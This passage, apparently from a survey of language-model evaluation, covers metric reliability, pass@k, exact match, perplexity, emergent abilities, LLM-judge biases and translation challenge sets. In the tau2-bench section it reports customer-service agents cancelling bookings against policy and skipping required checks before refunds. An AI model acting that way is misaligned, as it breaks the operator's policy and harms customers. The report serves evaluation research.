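As with translations, low agreement may come from noisy raters and not from a bad judge. For an average of several raters, it's possible to estimate how much the noise matters. If R is the typical correlation between two raters, the reliability of an average of k raters is

Rₖ = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

and even a perfect judge should not be expected to correlate with that average above √Rₖ.

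If we take the law students' alpha of 0.09 as a rough value for R, the reliability of their average is 0.23 and the ceiling is 0.48. GPT-5.5, the best of the three judges, reached 0.33, about two-thirds of the ceiling. Raina and colleagues concluded that the judges were consistent but not valid, because they agreed with each other on comprehensiveness (an alpha of 0.41) much more than they agreed with the students. The calculation suggests a milder conclusion, that the students' scores were too noisy to show how good the judges were. The judges weren't always consistent either, with an alpha of only 0.08 on how concise the analyses were.

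The students' low alpha slightly understates their agreement. Their scores for comprehensiveness were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but almost all of the scores were at the top of the scale, which lowers alpha. In the main comparison, the students and the judges all rated GPT-5.4's analyses highest when the prompt contained an expert's description of the court's method and lowest when it contained no guidance.

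Noise doesn't explain the low correlation between Qwen2.5 and the SummEval crowdworkers. By the same formula, the ceiling for that group was about 0.91, and the judge reached only 0.03 to 0.07. Correcting for noise would barely change these figures, because the correction depends only on how much raters agree with each other, and these raters did agree. It can't detect errors that the raters share.

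In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared five LLM judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students before any expert had graded the coach's advice. They point out that judges can agree with each other and still be inaccurate, for instance because they share a bias. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. One of the commercial judges reported hallucinations (invented content) that the other four did not, and without an expert's grades there is no way to tell whether that judge was wrong or the others missed them. DeShong and colleagues therefore use agreement between judges only to decide which ones are worth an expert's time.

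Some comparisons have no right answer, however expert the raters are. Zhang and colleagues had six people compare the freelance writers' summaries with GPT-3's, matched for length at just over 50 words. The six liked both equally overall, but each had stable preferences that differed from the others', and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.07). One of them had written some of the freelance summaries, mostly in their own words, yet chose GPT-3's 57% of the time, even though GPT-3 copied far more from the articles. With preferences this varied, another six people might have produced a clear winner.

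## Comparison with task results that can be checked

When a task has a result that can be checked, such as whether a program returns the right number, researchers can compare a metric with facts instead of raters' opinions, which can reasonably differ. BLEU and exact match do badly in such comparisons. Perplexity does well on base models, which haven't had instruction tuning, but becomes a poor guide once fine-tuning starts. LLM judges accept many correct answers that exact match rejects, but some have approved serious errors that a very simple rule catches.

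### Programs that resemble the reference

Researchers used to evaluate generated code much like a translation, by its BLEU score against a reference program. Changing one "<" to "<=" can break a program while barely lowering its BLEU score. Renaming all the variables doesn't change what the program does, but it removes most of the sequences that match the reference.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues compared programs' BLEU scores with their unit test results. A unit test runs the code on a particular input and checks the output. They wrote HumanEval, 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and had OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on public code, write many solutions to each problem. The BLEU scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped heavily, and incorrect solutions often scored higher than correct ones.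 Their plot of these scores covers only four randomly chosen problems, but *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) also found little correlation between BLEU and the share of a model's programs that worked.

Chen and colleagues used pass@k instead, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Generating exactly k programs per problem gives a noisy estimate, so they generated a larger number n (200 in their experiments), counted the c correct ones and computed

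pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k programs that contain no correct one.

Suppose 3 of 10 programs are correct. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs and 21 ways to choose five incorrect ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.832 here, and on average it underestimates the true value.

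A pass@k score is hard to interpret without knowing k. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100, but the second figure assumes a way to pick a working program out of the 100. Chen and colleagues tried picking without the tests, by taking the program with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one to which the model had assigned the highest average log-probability per token. For a version of Codex with further training, this raised the share of solved problems from 37.7% to 44.5%. Picking with the tests raised it to 77.5%, so picking by perplexity achieved about a sixth of the possible gain.

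CodeBLEU, a later variant of BLEU, also compares the grammatical structure of two programs and how data moves through them. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested these two components on 115 Java problems that require several threads to run at once. It used a model checker, which works through the orders in which the threads could run, to decide which programs were correct. The table shows six of the paper's 23 models.

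| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 91.3% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 79.1% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 82.6% | 0.55 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 41.7% | 62.6% | 0.46 |
| Zephyr 7B | 3.5% | 12.2% | 0.53 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 3.5% | 13.0% | 0.36 |

Zephyr's programs resembled the references almost as closely as GPT-4o's did, even though nearly all of Zephyr's failures were programs that didn't compile. CodeBLEU is still somewhat useful for ranking models, since its correlation with pass@1 over all 23 models is about 0.72. Without the four strongest models, the correlation drops to about 0.45. Much of the agreement therefore comes from separating the best models from the rest, as is also the case when BLEU is used to rank translation systems.

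The choice of k can also change a ranking. GPT-4o was behind Claude Opus 4.1 with one attempt and ahead of it with three.

Software researchers have slowly moved away from BLEU. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) still names BLEU and pass@k as two common metrics for generated code, but warns that overlap does not capture whether code works. The survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) describes BLEU and CodeBLEU as increasingly marginal.

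### Correct answers that exact match rejects

Short factual answers can also be checked by looking them up. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked twelve systems' answers to 301 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Two authors, who could use a search engine, judged every answer without knowing which system had written it, and a third settled their disagreements. The table compares their verdicts on five of the systems with those of exact match and of InstructGPT, an LLM grader that saw the reference answer.

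| System | Exact match | LLM grader | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 70.4% | 73.1% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 55.1% | 58.8% |

Exact match marked most of InstructGPT's correct answers wrong. It ranked InstructGPT far below DPR, an older system that copies its answers from Wikipedia passages, while people ranked InstructGPT well above DPR. Giving InstructGPT 64 examples showed it how short an answer should be. This raised its exact match score by 21 points but its true accuracy by only 4, so most of the apparent gain came from formatting.

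Exact match ranked the 12 systems poorly, though it could have ranked them correctly if it had marked them all down equally. Kendall's τ between its ranking and the human ranking was 0.23, which means the two agreed on the order of only about 62% of pairs. Token F1 reached 0.37 and the LLM grader 0.75.

Exact match rejected 493 correct answers. Half gave the reference answer in different words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" instead of "B. R. Ambedkar". About a fifth answered questions with many valid answers, and 15% were either more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" instead of "July 4, 1960". In some cases the reference was wrong.

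*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared five systems in a similar way, including GPT-4 and Bing Chat. On Natural Questions, matching against the reference put three of the ten pairs of systems in the wrong order. On TriviaQA, a second question set, it produced the same ranking as people. TriviaQA lists many alternative names for each answer, which probably explains the difference. Matching can work even for LLMs if the answer key lists enough acceptable answers.

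The LLM grader made the opposite mistake and accepted incorrect answers. Without examples in its prompt, InstructGPT tended to write long answers with extra details, some of them invented. People judged 86 of these answers incorrect, and the grader accepted 30 that contained unsupported claims. GPT-4 in the same role accepted only nine, but with either grader these errors favour the system that writes the longest answers.

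### Perplexity and benchmark scores in base models

Perplexity doesn't look at a model's answers at all, so it's surprising how well it predicts whether they will be correct. To compare models that split text into tokens differently, researchers convert perplexity to bits per character (BPC), the average number of bits needed to store each character of a text if the model's predictions are used to compress it:

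BPC = log₂(perplexity per token) × (tokens / characters)

A model with a perplexity of 8 and tokens averaging four characters has a bits-per-character (BPC) score of log₂(8)/4, or 0.75. A model with a perplexity of 12 and tokens averaging five characters has a BPC of log₂(12)/5, or about 0.72. The second model compresses text better despite its higher perplexity, because its tokens are longer on average.

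Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared the BPC of 31 base models from many organisations with their scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured BPC on web pages, code and academic papers from late 2023 to reduce the chance that a model had already seen the text. The correlation between average BPC and average benchmark score was −0.93, and a straight-line fit predicted the scores with an error of about 3 points. That error is small enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but too large to rank two models with similar scores.

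The text has to suit the benchmark. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues used general web pages to predict mathematics scores or code to predict general knowledge. They left three Qwen models out of the mathematics comparison because the models gave unusually high probabilities to benchmark questions, which suggested that they had been trained on those questions. All three scored higher than their BPC predicted. For these models, perplexity may have been a better guide to ability than the benchmark scores, since a model can memorise a benchmark's answers without getting better at predicting new text.

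A year later, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found no clear correlation between BPC and the published Python scores of newer code models. This was partly because some models did not answer in the expected format. On one benchmark, for example, the grading program could not extract any code from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's responses. Xuyang and colleagues gave each model a short round of training on 4,995 examples to teach it the format, after which only one of StarCoder2-3B's responses had this problem. They also tested more tasks and programming languages. BPC then had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the benchmark score. They suggest that earlier researchers saw a straight line because they had looked at only part of a curve.

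*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) supports a close link between validation loss and ability during pre-training. Validation loss is the logarithm of perplexity on text held back from training. Models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, all fell on a single curve when their benchmark results were plotted against validation loss.

Validation loss can stop tracking benchmark scores when a model trains on the same text too many times. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss eventually got worse, but its benchmark scores kept improving. To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, the model only has to assign the correct option a higher likelihood than the others. The gap in likelihood between correct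 and incorrect options kept widening even as the model's predictions of ordinary text got worse.

### What fine-tuning does to the link

Huang and colleagues excluded instruction-tuned models, whose perplexity on ordinary text is no longer a good guide to their usefulness. Perplexity also usually can't be computed for commercial chat models, because it requires the model's probability for every token of a given text, which the services rarely provide.

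*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) tested whether a base model's perplexity predicts how good the model will be after fine-tuning. It used 50 models that each had a billion parameters but differed in their pre-training. Perplexity was misleading for picking which of two models would do better after fine-tuning. Other indicators measured during pre-training cut the error rate by more than half.

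*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of a model pre-trained with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small during training. The version with a weight decay of 0.1 had a pre-training loss of 2.609 (a perplexity of about 13.6), and the version with a weight decay of 1.0 had a loss of 2.706 (about 15.0). After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the version with the worse perplexity did noticeably better. A developer choosing between the two by loss would have picked the weaker one, although lower loss still tended to go with better results overall.

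These findings are compatible with the single curve from 2026. When models range widely in size, loss mostly reflects large differences in ability. Among models of the same size, differences in loss are small, and how well a model adapts to new training can matter more.

Loss also remains useful for comparing fine-tuning runs if the test text resembles the task. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared runs that shared a model, dataset and training recipe. Lower validation loss tended to go with better results on customer tasks, with Spearman correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. At the weaker end of that range, a developer who chose between runs by loss would still make many wrong choices.

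### Sudden gains and all-or-nothing scoring

The choice of metric also affects how progress looks over time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. If abilities appear this suddenly, developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that all-or-nothing metrics create much of the suddenness with which abilities seem to emerge in larger models. For example, exact match counts a ten-token answer as right only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

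| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Per-token accuracy can climb steadily over several generations of models while exact match stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some of these jumps disappeared when they switched to a metric that gives partial credit, such as token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or changed to correct the answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that they were claiming that performance becomes more predictable under a continuous metric, not telling researchers to give up all-or-nothing metrics.

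*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found a similar pattern in real tasks. Across nineteen models, scores stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose sharply. The last step of one task was a simple division, which is unlikely to be a new ability for a large model. A more likely explanation is that small errors accumulated across the steps, so weaker models almost never reached the end without a mistake.

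Other researchers have found jumps that remain under continuous metrics. The 2022 paper had already shown jumps on three tasks under BLEU and ROUGE as well as exact match. The BLEU result is weak evidence against Schaeffer's argument, because BLEU rewards runs of four matching words and so has a threshold of its own. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is more convincing. It used multiple-choice questions and measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which involves no threshold. This probability stayed flat until pre-training loss fell below a certain level, then began to rise. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that jumps in modular arithmetic and some translation tasks also remain when the metric is changed.

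*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same kind of model repeatedly with different random starting points. On an addition task, some runs learned to handle longer numbers and others didn't, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with the loss on the worst-predicted token. That measure is continuous, but it depends on a single token, which makes it closer to all-or-nothing scoring than an average over all tokens would be.

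A continuous metric can also be the wrong one, because it can give credit for near misses when only the exact answer is useful. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), token edit distance on a word-unscrambling task improved steadily at first and then levelled off, and was only weakly related to the share of words that models unscrambled correctly.

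*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some sudden gains but not all of them. It makes sense for developers to use both continuous measures and metrics such as exact match or pass@k. A continuous measure can reveal progress that exact match hides. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, the smaller models' accuracy on mathematics and coding was close to chance, so the paper measured how well they predicted the correct answer. Exact match or pass@k is the better measure of whether the finished model can do the task.

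### LLM judges and verifiable answers

*JudgeBench* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) gave LLM judges pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising a better writer. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, even though judges of its generation agreed well with people about chat answers. Matching people's preferences seems to be easier for LLM judges than identifying the correct answer.

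LLM judges have improved since 2024, but they still miss errors that matter. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested them on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. An AI agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a database, for example by cancelling a booking, and a written policy limits which changes it may make. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the final database with the correct one, called the gold state. A company using such an agent with real customers has no gold state, so it may have an LLM judge read the transcript instead.

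GPT-4.1 mini judged 2,160 conversations twice. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases, but matched the gold-state score in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed on the gold state.

Im's counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of all conversations. If it had passed them all, it would have matched the gold-state score 53.4% of the time. Its kappa against that score is therefore only about 0.07. The 98.2% agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because two judges who each passed a random 96% of conversations would agree 92% of the time.

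The gold state could be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by hand without seeing the automatic scores. In 11 of these, the agent had changed the database when it should not have. Im compared the judges with a rule that needs no model and checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one happened. The judges in the table read full transcripts.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) | Agreement with people on task success |
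|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 | 58% |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| Gold state | 0 | 9 | 82% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the older models at judging task success, but it still passed about half of the forbidden changes. When given the policy, it caught all of them but also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had done everything right. The judges may have been responding to the tone of the conversation. In one case, the agent cancelled a booking against the policy, the exchange ended politely, and the judge passed it.

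The comparison was uneven because the rule used one fact per task from the benchmark's answer key that the judges didn't have, which was whether a change was expected. The rule also doesn't check whether a change was the right one. People found 53 conversations in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database, and the rule flagged only 24 of them. In most of the others, the agent had made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The differences between judges are uncertain because there were only 11 forbidden changes.

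Even so, many companies could list which types of request should lead to a change, and checking a log against that list takes almost no effort. An evaluator could do this check first and use a judge for any questions that remain.

### How developers report frontier capability in late 2026

The best-known measures of frontier models in late 2026 rely on checkable tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from a previous high of 169. A combined scale remains usable when models reach the top of any one benchmark, but it doesn't show which abilities improved.

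Models now quickly reach top scores on individual benchmarks. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Answers can be checked equally well in both setups, but the choice of setup changed the score by about 30 points.

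*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested the reliability of 18 models with 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try.

Pass@k hides this kind of unreliability because it requires only one success in k attempts. If 3 of a model's 10 programs are correct and we pick two at random, the chance that at least one works is 0.53, while the chance that both do is 0.07. The first figure is useful to a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best, but someone who lets an agent act without checking its work needs the second.

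### What checkable tests leave out

Passing the tests doesn't always mean that a program is correct. Huang and colleagues, who ran the CONCUR benchmark, read 115 programs that their model checker had passed and found nine that were wrong, for example because the threads never interacted. Their model checker is far more thorough than HumanEval's handful of tests per problem. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* notes that tests of this kind also don't measure whether code is readable, secure or easy to maintain.

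Checking only the final result can miss a bad process. Im cites research on tau2-bench's airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the agents' changes to the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct. For example, an agent might skip a required check before refunding a customer who happened to be entitled to the refund.

Test answers may also be in a model's training data. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 283 benchmarks and lists inflated scores from leaked test data among their main problems, along with cultural and linguistic bias. Newly written questions help with leaks only until they end up in training data too.

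Tests with checkable results leave out everything that has no single right answer, which is their largest omission. A program can check whether an email says a meeting has moved to Friday, but not whether the email is tactful.

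## Experiments that alter the text or the judging setup

Researchers can test a metric or a judge without human ratings or an answer key by changing one thing whose effect on quality is already known and comparing the scores before and after. Making a tactful email rude, or changing a correct "Friday" to "Monday", should lower the score. Showing a judge the same two answers in the opposite order should not affect the score, because the answers are no better or worse.

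When an experiment changes only the text or the judging setup, that change must have caused any difference in the score. Ordinary data rarely allow that conclusion. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) took 288 WMT24 passages with two human translations each, and scored a translation with no marked errors against the other, which served as the reference. The chrF score averaged 59.9 when the reference was also clean and 52.2 when it had errors. But COMETKiwi, which uses no reference, also scored the second group lower (0.895 against 0.963), so those passages were probably harder, and the faulty references may not explain the drop in chrF.

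These experiments can't show how often a metric's fault matters in practice. A metric that doesn't penalize wrong dates will still rank translation systems well if the systems rarely get dates wrong, or if they all do so equally often.

### Paraphrased references

Human translators tend to follow the word order and phrasing of the source, a style known as translationese. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) suspected that references in this style favour systems that translate the same way. They had linguists paraphrase the WMT 2019 English–German references "as much as possible" without changing the meaning, then rescored the 22 systems. In an earlier trial with milder instructions, the linguists changed so little that the scores hardly moved.

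With the paraphrased references, Kendall's τ between BLEU's ranking and the human one rose from 0.72 to 0.79, which means BLEU put about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems in the same order as people did. On the 2018 data, it rose from 0.75 to 0.91. BERTScore, chrF and YiSi-1 also improved. BLEU ranked Facebook's system, which people had rated best, sixth of the top seven with the standard references and first with the paraphrased ones.

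The effect was clearest for systems designed to write more natural German. One had extra training on sentence pairs that another model made by translating ordinary German text into English (back-translation). Another system rewrote its own output in a second step (post-editing).

| System | Human rating | BLEU, standard references | BLEU, paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
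| With post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

The worst system scores highest when the standard references are used. Scoring with the paraphrased references ranks the systems correctly, though gaps of 0.2 points are too small to trust on their own.

Freitag and colleagues looked at which four-word sequences in the output of Facebook's system matched the references. With the standard references, the most common was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which matched 28 times. The paraphrased references produced far fewer matches, but these carried more of the meaning, and the top ones included "from Christine Blasey Ford" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake".

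Raters judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the original references (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100), so the more accurate references were not the better ones to score against. Adding references didn't help much either. With all four sets, two standard and two paraphrased, BLEU had a τ of 0.75, lower than with a single paraphrased set, because most of the matches still came from the standard references.

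### Wrong numbers, names and negations

In 2022 researchers began to find that COMET, a learned metric, was sometimes worse than overlap metrics at penalizing errors that change the meaning, even though overlap metrics penalize "Monday" for "Friday" about as much as a harmless synonym. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) used COMET to pick the best of many candidate translations and found that its picks repeatedly contained wrong numbers and names. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, pointed out that BLEU and chrF are sensitive to such errors, even though they agree less with human raters overall. Adding word-level tags and sentence-level features to the training of learned metrics made them better at penalizing these errors.

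*The Inside Story* (2023) suggests a cause. COMET encodes each text separately, so two different numbers may get similar encodings because both are numbers. UniTE, a learned metric that encodes the texts together, detects such errors more easily.

The result also depends on how hard the test is. Most neural metrics had little difficulty with altered numbers at WMT in 2021, but *ACES* (2022) called that setup overly simplistic. Like the two meeting sentences, its own test pairs a correct paraphrase with an incorrect translation that looks more like the reference. The incorrect translation has a wrong number or name.

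Kim and colleagues tested newer metrics by altering the reference instead of the translation, in 705 passages each of German, Chinese and Korean. One alteration added or removed a negation, the kind of change that turns "the drug improved symptoms" into "the drug did not improve symptoms". All five reference-based metrics usually gave a lower score, as they should, but the drop was small. For chrF, BERTScore, XCOMET and MetricX-24, it was at most a fifth of the drop after replacing the whole reference with a neighbouring sentence.

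Kim and colleagues treat a larger drop in score as better, which is debatable. The translation is still correct, so a metric with access to the source should arguably ignore the damaged reference. The same doubt applies to another of their criticisms, that learned metrics barely lower their scores when the reference is in the wrong language, because that reference still has the right meaning and a multilingual metric can use it.

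Their main claim is that no metric detects a swapped name. chrF gave a higher score with the altered reference in 98% of cases, by an average of 43 points. Swapping a name alone can't raise the score, because a correct translation contains the original name and would lose matching characters. GPT-5.5 made the swaps, and in the German example in the paper's appendix it also reworded the rest of the sentence. It probably made many references more like the machine translations, so the figures are weak evidence about whether metrics detect swapped names.

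The negation test shows that a fault in individual scores can leave the ranking of systems almost unchanged. When Kim and colleagues ranked nine systems with the altered references, at most two of the 36 pairs changed order, presumably because all the systems' scores fell by about the same amount.

Testers can also choose errors that matter to particular readers. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) had specialists in Classical Chinese list the mistakes in LLM translations of 150 passages that would mislead a scholar, such as calling a duke a king or leaving out who is speaking. They used these to build 1,031 pairs of translations that differ by one error, plus 334 pairs that differ only in acceptable ways, such as the spacing of a name. Every metric distinguished real translations from unrelated or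 scrambled ones, but each missed some kinds of error. MetricX-24 did best overall. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025) ran 29 metrics on altered texts in six Indian languages and likewise found that different metrics are sensitive to different changes.

### WMT's challenge sets

WMT invites researchers to submit challenge sets, collections of examples designed to make metrics fail. Lavie and colleagues describe four from 2025.

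CoDrift contains 3,326 translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Reference-free metrics, including COMETKiwi and MetricX, often gave them high scores. An LLM translator could plausibly fail this way, since it may keep writing after it has finished translating.

GAMBIT+ tests for gender bias. Its source sentences mention an occupation without specifying the person's gender, and each has a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise identical, so the two should score nearly the same. Every metric that Lavie and colleagues report on gave them significantly different scores. The average gap in normalised scores was over 100% for UvA-MT, an LLM judge, and over 70% for rankedCOMET, a learned metric, but under 4% for the Polycand metrics. Most metrics favoured the masculine version, but often favoured the feminine one for jobs such as nursing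 and cleaning. The test has over 8,500 source texts for each of 33 language combinations, so chance can't explain the large gaps. The Polycand results show that a metric can largely avoid the bias.

*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) built the third set from poor translations and unusual cases, and scores on text that mixed languages were erratic. Translation metrics and LLM judges have both sometimes given high scores to empty or uninformative answers. The fourth set, on African languages, measures agreement with human raters and doesn't alter any text.

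WMT26 kept challenge sets as a separate task. The conference programme on Machine Translate lists new sets on gender bias across occupations and on whether metrics treat omitted and added content differently. *MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) extends the method to whole documents, where a translation can be inconsistent even if each sentence is correct.

### Swapping the order of two answers

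Researchers can test an LLM judge by changing how the answers are presented without changing the answers themselves. The simplest test is to show the judge two answers, then show them again in reverse order. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers, and GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the rate to 77.5%.

Judges have improved since then. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) audited eight of them: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. Its bias tests used LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs chosen to mislead a careless judge. Swapping the order of the answers changed the smallest Qwen3's verdict on 32% of pairs and the MiniMax models' verdicts on 12% to 15%. More accurate judges changed their verdicts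 less often, with a correlation of −0.96 across the eight, but this finding rests on one dataset and two model families.

A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily more accurate. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a significant gain. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a significant gain, and only on two of three datasets.

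MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release in the audit, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. If one answer is right and the judge picks a different one each time, one of its two verdicts is wrong, so order alone accounts for errors in about 7% of its judgements.

The usual remedy is to run both orders and call the result a tie if the verdicts differ. This cancels any general preference for the first or second answer, but the remaining verdicts can still be wrong. The smallest Qwen3 had an accuracy of 46.3% and kept its verdict on 68% of pairs when the order was swapped. If it was right half the time on the other pairs, it was right on only about 45% of those where it was consistent. Scoring each answer in a separate prompt, as DeShong and colleagues did, avoids order effects altogether, but the judge no longer compares the answers directly.

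### Adding length and formatting

Yang and colleagues also padded answers with a fixed piece of harmless text that added no information. By their measure, this biased 54.7% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and about 13% of the MiniMax models'. A developer can get a similar effect by asking a model for more detail. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate there against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be verbose.

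AlpacaEval's developers responded in 2024 with length-controlled win rates. They fit a logistic regression that predicted the judge's choice from the models being compared, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the answers. They then set the length difference to zero and computed the predicted win rate. This narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the leaderboard's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

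A gap of nearly ten points remains, and some of it may be deserved, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. The regression can't fully separate padding from useful detail, and it ignores formatting. Chatbot Arena's operators later applied the same idea to users' votes and also controlled for headings, lists and bold text. Length had the largest effect, and some smaller models, including GPT-4o mini, dropped in the ranking after the correction. People evidently respond to presentation too, so a judge that copies their preferences will probably do the same.

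### Judging one's own model family

A judge may score text from its own model family too generously. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave itself one about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers thought the data were too limited to call this a bias.

Researchers disagree about why judges favour their own text. DeShong and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges recognised their own text and favoured it, and later work that linked the preference to how familiar the text was, regardless of who wrote it. If judges favour their own model family, an evaluator can use a judge from another family, but that may not be enough if they favour familiar text, because many models train on text that other models wrote.

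A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Distinguishing merit from bias requires a measure of quality independent of the judge, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check the answers. Much of the self-preference of capable models was deserved. But judges also preferred their own answers when those answers were wrong. Stronger models were wrong less often, but showed more self-preference when they were. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this harmful self-preference.

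DeShong and colleagues tested whether judges favor models from their own family, using two dental hygiene coaches, one fine-tuned from Qwen3 and the other from Granite. The test had no answer key, so judges from neither family served as a control. If a Qwen judge favors the Qwen coach more than a control judge does, that suggests bias, because a real difference in quality should affect both judges' assessments. None of the five judges met the criterion for bias, but this is weak evidence that the bias is absent because the test covered only 200 scenarios. Both coaches were also trained on text written by Claude, which may have made them sound less like their own families.

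### Panels, debates and reference answers

If single judges make mistakes, taking a majority vote seems an obvious remedy. It works well when the mistakes are independent. A judge that is right 70% of the time would be right 84% of the time by majority over five independent votes. Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from one judge are far from independent. To predict the accuracy of a jury, they let the chance q of a correct vote vary from question to question:

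q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1

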